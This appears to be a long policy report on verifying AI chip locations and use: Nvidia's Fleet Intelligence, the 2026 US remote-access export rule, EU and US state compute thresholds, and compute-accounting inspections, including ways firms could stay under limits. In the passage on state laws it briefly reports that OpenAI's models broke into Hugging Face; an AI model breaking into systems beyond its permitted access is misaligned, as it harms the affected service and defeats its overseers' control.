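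Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service but can't change the server's settings. On newer chips, it also collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration. The chip signs these measurements with its built-in credentials, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. This check runs daily.

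This attestation is good evidence that a chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. It doesn't establish the chip's location, which requires landmarks or another source of information. Nvidia has used network delays to estimate location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But the company has not explained exactly how it will check locations for government audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes.

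Attestation in Fleet Intelligence also works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor older Hopper chips but can't cryptographically confirm their identity. This is a serious gap because Hopper chips include the H200s that Washington licensed for China and those in Super Micro's allegedly diverted servers. The limitation may lie more in Nvidia's service than in the hardware, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has worked on H100s, which are also Hopper chips.

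Nvidia first required Fleet Intelligence only for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, but a company that wanted neither did not have to enrol. Nvidia also did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

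On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where, and Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. Nvidia made the announcement just before its executives were due to testify in Congress about diversion. It did not give a start date and has not said what will happen to companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia can refuse to sell them more chips, but its ban on Megaspeed showed how a buyer might turn to other suppliers.

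Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Megaspeed had imported. ChinaTalk estimates that even if all of them were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute. Coverage should grow quickly if Nvidia enforces the requirement, because neoclouds buy a lot of chips.

The requirement would have worked well in Megaspeed's case. With Fleet Intelligence on every server, Nvidia could have seen much sooner how many of Megaspeed's chips were not reporting, though it would still have had to find out whether those chips were in China or still in boxes. Super Micro's customer, Company-1, is a harder case because it supposedly bought the servers for its own use and so might not have counted as a neocloud.

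### Back doors, privacy and cost

China's government fears that American tracking could conceal a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get into a chip or switch it off. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denies that its chips contain hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors. Fleet Intelligence's program is open source, so anyone can inspect it, and customers install it themselves.

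These assurances cover the monitoring program better than the chip. A buyer can read the program's code but can't easily examine all the firmware beneath it, which Nvidia writes and updates. However, every Nvidia customer already has to trust that firmware, whether or not it is used for location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that a software update for location checks would add no hardware vulnerabilities.

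China has more reason to worry about what some advocates would like to add later. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip if nobody could verify its location, and AI Frontiers mentions a similar idea. Neither the Act, as Eastland describes it, nor Fleet Intelligence includes such a feature. But a foreign government could reasonably worry that a future American administration would demand it once the tracking system existed.

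This worry may have little effect on sales to China, since Nvidia has already stopped shipping its licensed chips there. It could matter more in countries that want good relations with both the United States and China, where buyers could turn to Huawei. Supporters reply that tracking could also increase sales, because Washington might allow more exports to a country if it could check that the chips stayed there.

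Privacy advocates have compared location verification with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal that would have given officials access to encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied in AI Frontiers that a delay-based check would reveal only the chip's approximate location and nothing about the customer's data or work. He is right if the chip only exchanges messages with a landmark server, because those messages contain little more than a signed random number.

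Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a chip's location. Its readings include power use, temperature, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. They don't include customers' files or model weights, but they could reveal that business was slow or that a large job had started, which a cloud company might not want a supplier or a foreign government to know. Fleet Intelligence is convenient because Nvidia has already built it, but an anti-smuggling check needs very little of this data. Regulators who want only a location could require a separate, simpler tool to avoid exposing the rest.

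The industry also objected that tracking might not work. Trade associations argued in a letter that the technology was untested and needed years more study, according to the CAIS Action Fund. The campaigners replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based verification technically feasible. The objection became harder to defend once Nvidia decided to require a tool for proving location. It still has some force against a rushed worldwide mandate, because the H100 prototype was rudimentary and the accuracy figures of 270 and 44 km come from one chip each.

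Direct costs to exporters look small, because Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free and chipmakers could share a landmark network. Operators would have to install and maintain the software, and those that keep their most sensitive machines off the internet would need another way to verify where those machines are. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, resellers with business in Malaysia and Singapore will also have to adapt, though partly because of separate new rules on remote access.

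The government may find it harder to act on the results. BIS would have to decide which silent chips deserved an investigation and then send someone to look. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give it all the resources it needs. The Commerce Department's long delay in blacklisting Megaspeed also shows that better information does not guarantee a decision.

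### What a chip's location does not reveal

Location checks would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved. Their owners have no reason to install new firmware or let the chips respond to the servers that check location, and the US government can't make them. The Act could stop China's stock of smuggled chips from growing, and the existing chips would lose value as they wore out or became obsolete.

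A chip's failure to reply is also ambiguous, because the chip could be switched off in a Malaysian warehouse, waiting for electricity, or in a truck on its way to Shenzhen. Officials would need a registry to know that the chip should be online, and an inspection or return request to find out why it wasn't.

Location verification does not cover Chinese-made chips, and Huawei has no reason to help the United States locate its Ascend processors. ChinaTalk estimates that domestic chips make up about a third of China's compute and that chips Chinese companies rent abroad make up slightly more. The rented chips would pass every location test because they are where their owners say they are. If Moonshot rented Nvidia chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, even a perfect tracking system would have shown only that the chips were in Thailand.

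ChinaTalk estimates that diverted chips make up only about 16% of China's compute, so stopping all smuggling would still leave Chinese developers with most of their compute. Location data could still show officials where thousands of chips are running together. IAPS suggests this might indicate that someone is training a large model, and roughly how large the model is.

The officials would then have to ask the data centre's owner who was using the chips and for what. A chip sends a landmark the same reply whether it is training a model, testing a model's safeguards or forecasting the weather. A meter on the chip that counted its operations would be more informative, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes such meters as still needing research and development. Even an exact count would not show whether the developer had tested its model for dangerous abilities.

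## The November 2026 US rule: reporting chip sales and rented compute

A Chinese company can train a model from Beijing on chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the chips will pass every location check. US export controls generally did not restrict such rentals until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence for the larger rentals and requires chip sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent presidential order.

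### How much compute Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knew of no cloud company that tells the public or the US government how much compute it rents to Chinese customers, so King could only set limits on the amount. American chip designers sold or deployed roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Excluding chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves 16 million. The leading American laboratories use about 5 million of those, and further deductions leave an upper limit of about 9 million for rent. Chinese companies don't rent every available chip, so the true figure must be far lower. Reported deals add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the real amount is probably close to that if the reports are accurate.

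A second calculation gives some support to ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. One ChinaTalk analyst counted chips, while another estimated how many China would need to train and run its models. According to ChinaTalk, they compared results only after both had finished, and both arrived at a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 1.8 million of these are in China, which leaves about 1 million rented abroad. The second analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork, and the close agreement may be partly luck.

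In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's future capacity under five- to seven-year contracts, so the new rule affects existing agreements as well as future ones.

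### The change in BIS's position

BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023, BIS barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The 2023 rule did not explicitly mention rented compute, and many companies assumed that rentals were still allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for chips then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres served Chinese customers.

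BIS now says the 2023 wording already covered some of these rentals. It holds that an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to come forward. BIS's reading could make Moonshot's alleged use of GB300s in Thailand a problem even if it only rented them, depending on how much of the data centre it used. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

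Nvidia had set a similar limit shortly before the rule came out. It told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

BIS's power to control rentals is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing the rule.

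### Which rentals need a licence

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Iran or North Korea, so it includes a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so the requirement can apply even if the exporter isn't certain.

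The duty also continues after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian data centre lawfully buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rents them all to Tencent. The operator then needs a licence because the chips' use has changed, even though they have not moved. According to National Law Review, sellers must warn buyers of this requirement when they supply the chips.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of compute but doesn't define the term. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Tencent's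 Japanese deal is about 50 times that size.

An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips in another country, so its main leverage is over the operator's next purchase. A company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips has good reason to comply, but one that already has all the chips it needs may be willing to take the risk.

BIS exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a website shows each user. A&O Shearman notes that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to choose TikTok videos but not to run a chatbot. The provider must file a report to use the exemption. Somebody would also have to check that the customer does not switch the chips to training a language model, since the same H100s can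 do both.

The rule appears to leave out chips inside the United States, because it regulates exports and later transfers abroad. But a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would raise much the same safety questions as one that rents them in Malaysia.

### What a developer could train below the limit

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. The limit is therefore:

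12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. It is small compared with the 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s, that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each middle-tier country import over three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

But 750 chips can do a lot of training if a developer is patient. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 750 of them would perform:

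750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about three quarters of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, one of China's leading models of 2025. The table shows how long the same 750 chips would take to train various Chinese models.

| Model | Training operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 96 days |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 115 days |
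| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 127 days |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about 1 year |
| Largest Chinese runs, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 2 years |

These times cover only the final training run and assume nothing goes wrong. A developer would also need chips for experiments and for later stages of training. Still, a Chinese company could train a model like V4-Flash on rented chips without anyone applying for a licence. The limit would be a much bigger obstacle to training the next K3, since a model that took two years to train would be out of date when it was finished.

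A developer might also rent just under 750 H100s from each of several providers. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share work and resources as a unified system, which makes it hard to spread one large training run across several sites without reaching the limit. But separate experiments and separate copies of a finished model don't need to share a network. A developer could run experiments with one provider and serve customers with three others, and none of the providers would necessarily know about the rest.

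The rule also does not settle whether the compute rented by several Chinese customers in one data centre must be added together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If it must, ten customers with 100 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit. If not, the data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of them, or 7,000 in all, without a licence.

### What sellers must learn about customers

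Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, a seller must now get information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the problem before shipping.

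The checks extend to customers' customers. If a data centre rents chips to an American start-up that trains a model for Alibaba, the rule treats this as giving Alibaba access. Operators may need to change their contracts to find out who their customers' customers are, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring information about models. An operator may need to know whether its customer is training a model for a Chinese company, but it does not have to ask how large the model is or whether anyone will test it.

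An earlier BIS policy already addressed what customers do with compute. Avellar and Grunewald note that under this policy, Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an arms-embargoed country. This is closer to a safety rule, but it depends on knowing what the model is for. Providers have little reason to investigate, and customers planning to build a weapon are unlikely to tell them.

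Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for risky customers. A seller would collect the names of the customer's owners and executives, the addresses where the customer will use the chips, and a statement of what it will use them for. Software would compare these details with company registries and government blacklists. They rate the method moderately effective, since a database can be out of date and a determined buyer can set up a respectable front company. The Super Micro indictment describes a harder problem, in which the seller's employees allegedly helped falsify the customer's documents.

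Independent auditors could examine whether sellers carry out their checks. BIS would need to accredit these auditors, and it has no system for doing so. The audits would also depend on sellers reporting which customers had bought enough chips to need checking. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing these reports with shipping records.

### Licences and monthly reports for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is unusually high. BIS will judge each application individually, based partly on how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. It can add more countries, and has threatened measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

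Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft, for example, could equip its own data centre in Malaysia this way. It would still need the other licence if it rented more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

The National Law Review lists what each report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
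- the final destination and any additional end users
- the chips' export-control classification, product name and product code
- their TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Exporters must file by the first business day of the following month. The reports will give BIS a fairly current picture of where American companies are sending chips in Southeast Asia and Brazil. If an operator reported 10,000 chips and an inspector found 6,000, BIS would have reason to ask about the rest. But the rule doesn't require exporters to report serial numbers, so the reports alone would not create the registry needed for location checks and return requests.

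The reports also cover only some transactions. BIS would learn about other buyers in the five countries from licence applications, while its information about data centres elsewhere depends on sellers and operators recognising that they need a licence. The rule doesn't require cloud companies to report regularly on everyone who rents their chips, so the government still won't have the total that King could not find.

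A safety regulator would learn very little from these reports. Exporters do not have to state what anyone will train on the chips, how many operations the training will take, what dangerous abilities the model might have or who will test its safeguards.

### Earlier US reporting on training and safety

The US government briefly collected much more of this information. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about large training runs. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report how they protected the training process and the model's weights from theft. They also had to provide results from red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous, and describe what they had done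 to reduce the risks.

The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That is more than 130 times the limit in the new rental rule. BIS proposed making the reports quarterly in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the agency finalized the proposal.

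The 2023 reporting duty would not have told officials much about China's models. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over American industry, and the largest Chinese training runs were still about a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in 2026. The duty was better suited to companies like OpenAI, whose safety tests officials could have compared from one model to the next. Reporting to the government also didn't guarantee good testing, since developers ran the tests and described the results themselves.

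A second proposal, which BIS made in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the dates of the training run and an estimate of the operations involved. BIS had not adopted the proposal when Biden left office. It would have covered a Chinese company that rented from an American provider anywhere in the world, but not Alibaba's cloud, which reportedly supplied the chips for Kimi K3.

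| Measure | Who reports | Chips or customers | Training runs | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, revoked | Developers and owners of very large clusters | Cluster location and computing power | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 cloud proposal, not adopted under Biden | American cloud companies | Customer's identity | Yes, if large and potentially dangerous | No |
| Monthly reports under the 2026 rule | Exporters supplying American companies in five countries | Parties, chip type, quantity and destination | No | No |

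The 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule could work together. Under the proposal, the cloud company would identify a customer that was training a powerful model, and the rule's licence requirement would let BIS stop the rental or attach conditions to it. Under the 2026 rule alone, BIS can refuse a Chinese customer because of who owns it, but it may not know whether the customer's models are dangerous.

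### Malaysia's plan and audits of cloud companies

The new rule depends on records that host countries may not have. In November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. By 1 December, Malaysia was asking the United States for the names of companies that had imported advanced Nvidia chips. Johari said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

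With both figures, officials could compare each data centre's imports with its electricity use instead of relying on national totals. But the figures would be almost useless for checking rentals, because the 750 H100s allowed under the US limit would draw less than 1 megawatt, and meter readings don't show who the customer is.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's government tracks how the country's data centres use advanced chips and could help American officials to check, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Only 1% of Nvidia's chips are used in Singapore, although it accounted for 22% of the company's revenue from chip sales in 2025. Wong said most of the other chips sold through Singapore go straight to their final destination without entering the country. Even good records of Singapore's data centres would therefore give officials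 little information about most of the chips that companies buy through it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the cloud companies. An auditor would examine billing records, usage data and logs of which chips the company assigned to each customer, then add up the operations available to each one. Kimi K2's training run would be fairly easy to spot in such records, because the customer would owe about $6 million at $3 per chip-hour.

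An audit of this kind could close a gap in the new rule, which limits how much computing power a customer has at one time but not the total it uses. A company could rent 700 H100s for a year without reaching the limit and still perform almost as many operations as DeepSeek needed to train V4-Pro. An auditor would detect this by adding up the company's invoices.

But customers could split their work among several providers. Cloud companies would have to share information to detect this, much as banks do to catch fraud, and they may not want to discuss their customers with competitors. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting them to large customers in risky countries. They also warn that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may need little compute, so audits of large customers could miss them.

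Billing records would not prove what the customer was doing, either. Months of steady use of one connected block of chips might suggest training, but a popular chatbot can also keep chips busy. The auditor would have to ask the customer whether it had tested its model.

### Would the rule make safety worse?

ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies would lose more than a third of their compute if they could no longer rent any abroad. The actual loss should be smaller because of the exemptions, the licences BIS may grant and the rentals that fall below the limit. But it could still make the shortage considerably worse, and people at Chinese laboratories had already told Graylin and colleagues that American restrictions left them fewer resources for testing.

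But without a licence, a Chinese developer could still rent enough compute to test finished models. 750 H100s could run Kimi K2 on the 1,000 evaluation tasks discussed earlier in about five hours. The rule could do more harm to monitoring that needs a lot of compute and to research that involves training many models.

The rule may also help Huawei. A Chinese developer that can neither import Nvidia's best chips nor rent many of them has more reason to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and steady customers would help Huawei improve its products. American officials would then know even less about the developer's compute, because US companies would not supply the chips or the cloud service. Developers could also replace rented chips with diverted Nvidia chips, which are harder to trace.

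Supporters of the rule can reply that Beijing was already pushing its companies to use domestic chips. Huawei also can't quickly replace a million rented H100-equivalents, as DeepSeek's long wait for new Ascend systems suggests. In the short term, the rule would probably slow Chinese developers more than it helped Huawei. The effect over several years is much harder to predict because it depends on how fast Huawei can increase production.

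BIS could reduce the conflict between restricting compute and learning how developers use it. It will consider licences for data centres case by case, so it could approve a large rental on condition that the customer tests its models for dangerous abilities and shares the results with an outside auditor. The rule does not require such a condition, and Chinese companies might refuse it. But it would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones, because the cloud company could cut off a customer that broke it.

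## Training-compute thresholds: can governments check how chips are used?

US export rules regulate chips, while laws in the European Union, California and New York place safety duties on developers that use more than a set number of operations to train a model. These duties cover testing, which the chip rules leave out. But the laws depend on developers' own counts of operations, and regulators have few ways to check those counts.

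### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include an estimate of the compute and the method used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, even if the developer never reported it.

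The developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods and document red-team tests (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the machines that store it against attack. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

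The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply (Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*). The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its availability in the EU, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some of them about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began.

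California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. New York's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)). The New York act's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, publish their risk assessments before releasing a model, and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use (Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026)). California also requires published frameworks and protects whistleblowers.

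| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main safety duty | Evaluate the model and reduce risks | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments |
| Incident reports | Required for serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
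| Who calculates the compute | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The two state laws leave developers more freedom to choose their own tests. They also have gaps in their reporting requirements. The Institute for Progress found that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Illinois will add independent compliance audits at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A proposed second New York law would also add such audits and might limit the computing resources that developers use (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)).

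Checking the compute figure is harder than checking whether a company has published a document. Ansari compared the EU's law, the revoked US reporting duty and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found that none included an independent technical way to verify what developers reported. The European Commission can fine a company for giving false answers. It can also test the finished model, but tests of the model's abilities can't show how many operations were used to train it.

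### How capable models stay below a threshold

Checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on the developer's records, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, the main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the EU threshold. The AI Act also counts later work that makes a model more capable, such as fine-tuning, and 750 H100s could perform enough operations to reach the threshold in about 12 days. V4-Pro may therefore be above it, but an outsider can't tell without knowing how much later training DeepSeek did. There is no sign that DeepSeek was trying to stay below the threshold, but a developer that wanted to could understate the number of training tokens, which the published weights do not reveal.

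Hidden chips make it easier for a developer to understate its training compute. If the Commission asked for chip records, a developer with a diverted cluster could hand over genuine records from its lawful chips and leave out the rest. Splitting a run between countries has a similar effect. The law still counts the total, but if a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations were divided equally among cloud companies in three countries, each company would record only 4 × 10²⁴. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and training a leading model this way is still much harder.

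Developers can stay below a threshold without hiding anything if they use more efficient methods. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and with 3.7 × 10²⁴ a year after that, which is below every threshold in the table. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when it answers, which uses compute after training has ended. The Commission can designate models on other grounds, which partly addresses the problem if its staff notice a dangerous model in time.

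Compute thresholds also exclude most people who modify an open-weight model. The EU's guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model only if their changes take more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If Kimi K3 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, like the largest Chinese runs, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Training K3 further on 100 million tokens, perhaps to remove its safeguards, would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

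Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU figure from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because leading developers use far more compute than they did when the law was written. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. Such efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. A higher threshold suits a law aimed at the few most advanced developers, while a lower one suits a law aimed at particular dangers, such as help with building a weapon. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10²⁵ figure as under review.

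Despite these faults, compute has an advantage over test results as a trigger for developers' duties. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, so the duties can start before the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Governments could rely less on developers' figures if they could check what chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Inspectors count the chips in a data centre, and its owner logs what each chip did. The inspectors verify part of the log. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

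Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 H100s and that an agreement bans runs above 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform the following in 90 days:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

To rule out a forbidden run, the owner would have to account for at least 68% of the chip-hours. Over a year, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the owner would have to account for 92% of the chip-hours. A developer willing to train slowly could therefore spread a run across small amounts of unaccounted chip time, unless inspectors kept a running total from one period to the next.

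Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as ready to use because the companies already collect them. But these records don't cover chips that a developer owns.

An inspector could not tell from chip-hour totals whether the developer had run safety tests, because the tests use so little computing. The 1,000-task programme estimated earlier for Kimi K2 would take about 3,600 chip-hours, while this data centre would supply 21.6 million in a quarter.

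### Telling training from other work

Inspectors would need less information from the owner if they could recognise training from the outside. Large training runs draw high, sustained power and move a lot of data between chips. Ansari reports that software using such signals identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, in tests where no one tried to disguise the work.

Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms, because most jobs would be permitted. If ten of 1,000 jobs were forbidden and the software classified both kinds correctly 95% of the time, it would catch nine or ten forbidden jobs and wrongly flag about 50 permitted ones. Inspectors could follow up on these roughly 60 cases if the owner cooperated. Telling jobs apart would be harder in practice than in the tests, though, because permitted and forbidden training may look alike. Software that uses only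 power readings can also confuse training with climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often that happens.

Another option is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Training a trillion-parameter model across many groups normally means repeatedly exchanging updates for all the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is two terabytes, which would take over half an hour at one gigabyte per second. The chips could still run a chatbot, because sending users 100,000 tokens of text per second would need less than a thousandth of that capacity.

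Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the site. Ansari considers limits on the external network achievable in the near term but limits built into chips speculative. Developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller data exchanges, so a limit that works today may not work in a few years.

Neither approach would help a safety regulator much. A safety evaluation runs a finished model, so its power use looks like that of serving customers. Reinforcement learning may also be hard to recognise, because the model spends much of that training generating answers.

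### Training records and secure chips

A developer could prove more by keeping records that let others repeat parts of its training. During training, it would regularly save the model's weights and note which data came next. An inspector would pick random segments between saved copies, train from the saved weights on the same data, and check whether the result matched the next copy. Re-running 1% of Kimi K2's training would take about 21,000 chip-hours, or two weeks on 64 H100s. If a developer had falsified 10% of the segments, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

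These records could show whether a developer used a forbidden data set or carried out the safety training it had promised, but they also contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the segments in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Ansari says the method still needs research and development, partly because researchers have not yet designed versions that are both secure and efficient. The method also shows only that the declared run is genuine, so inspectors would still need chip-hour accounts to rule out a second, secret run.

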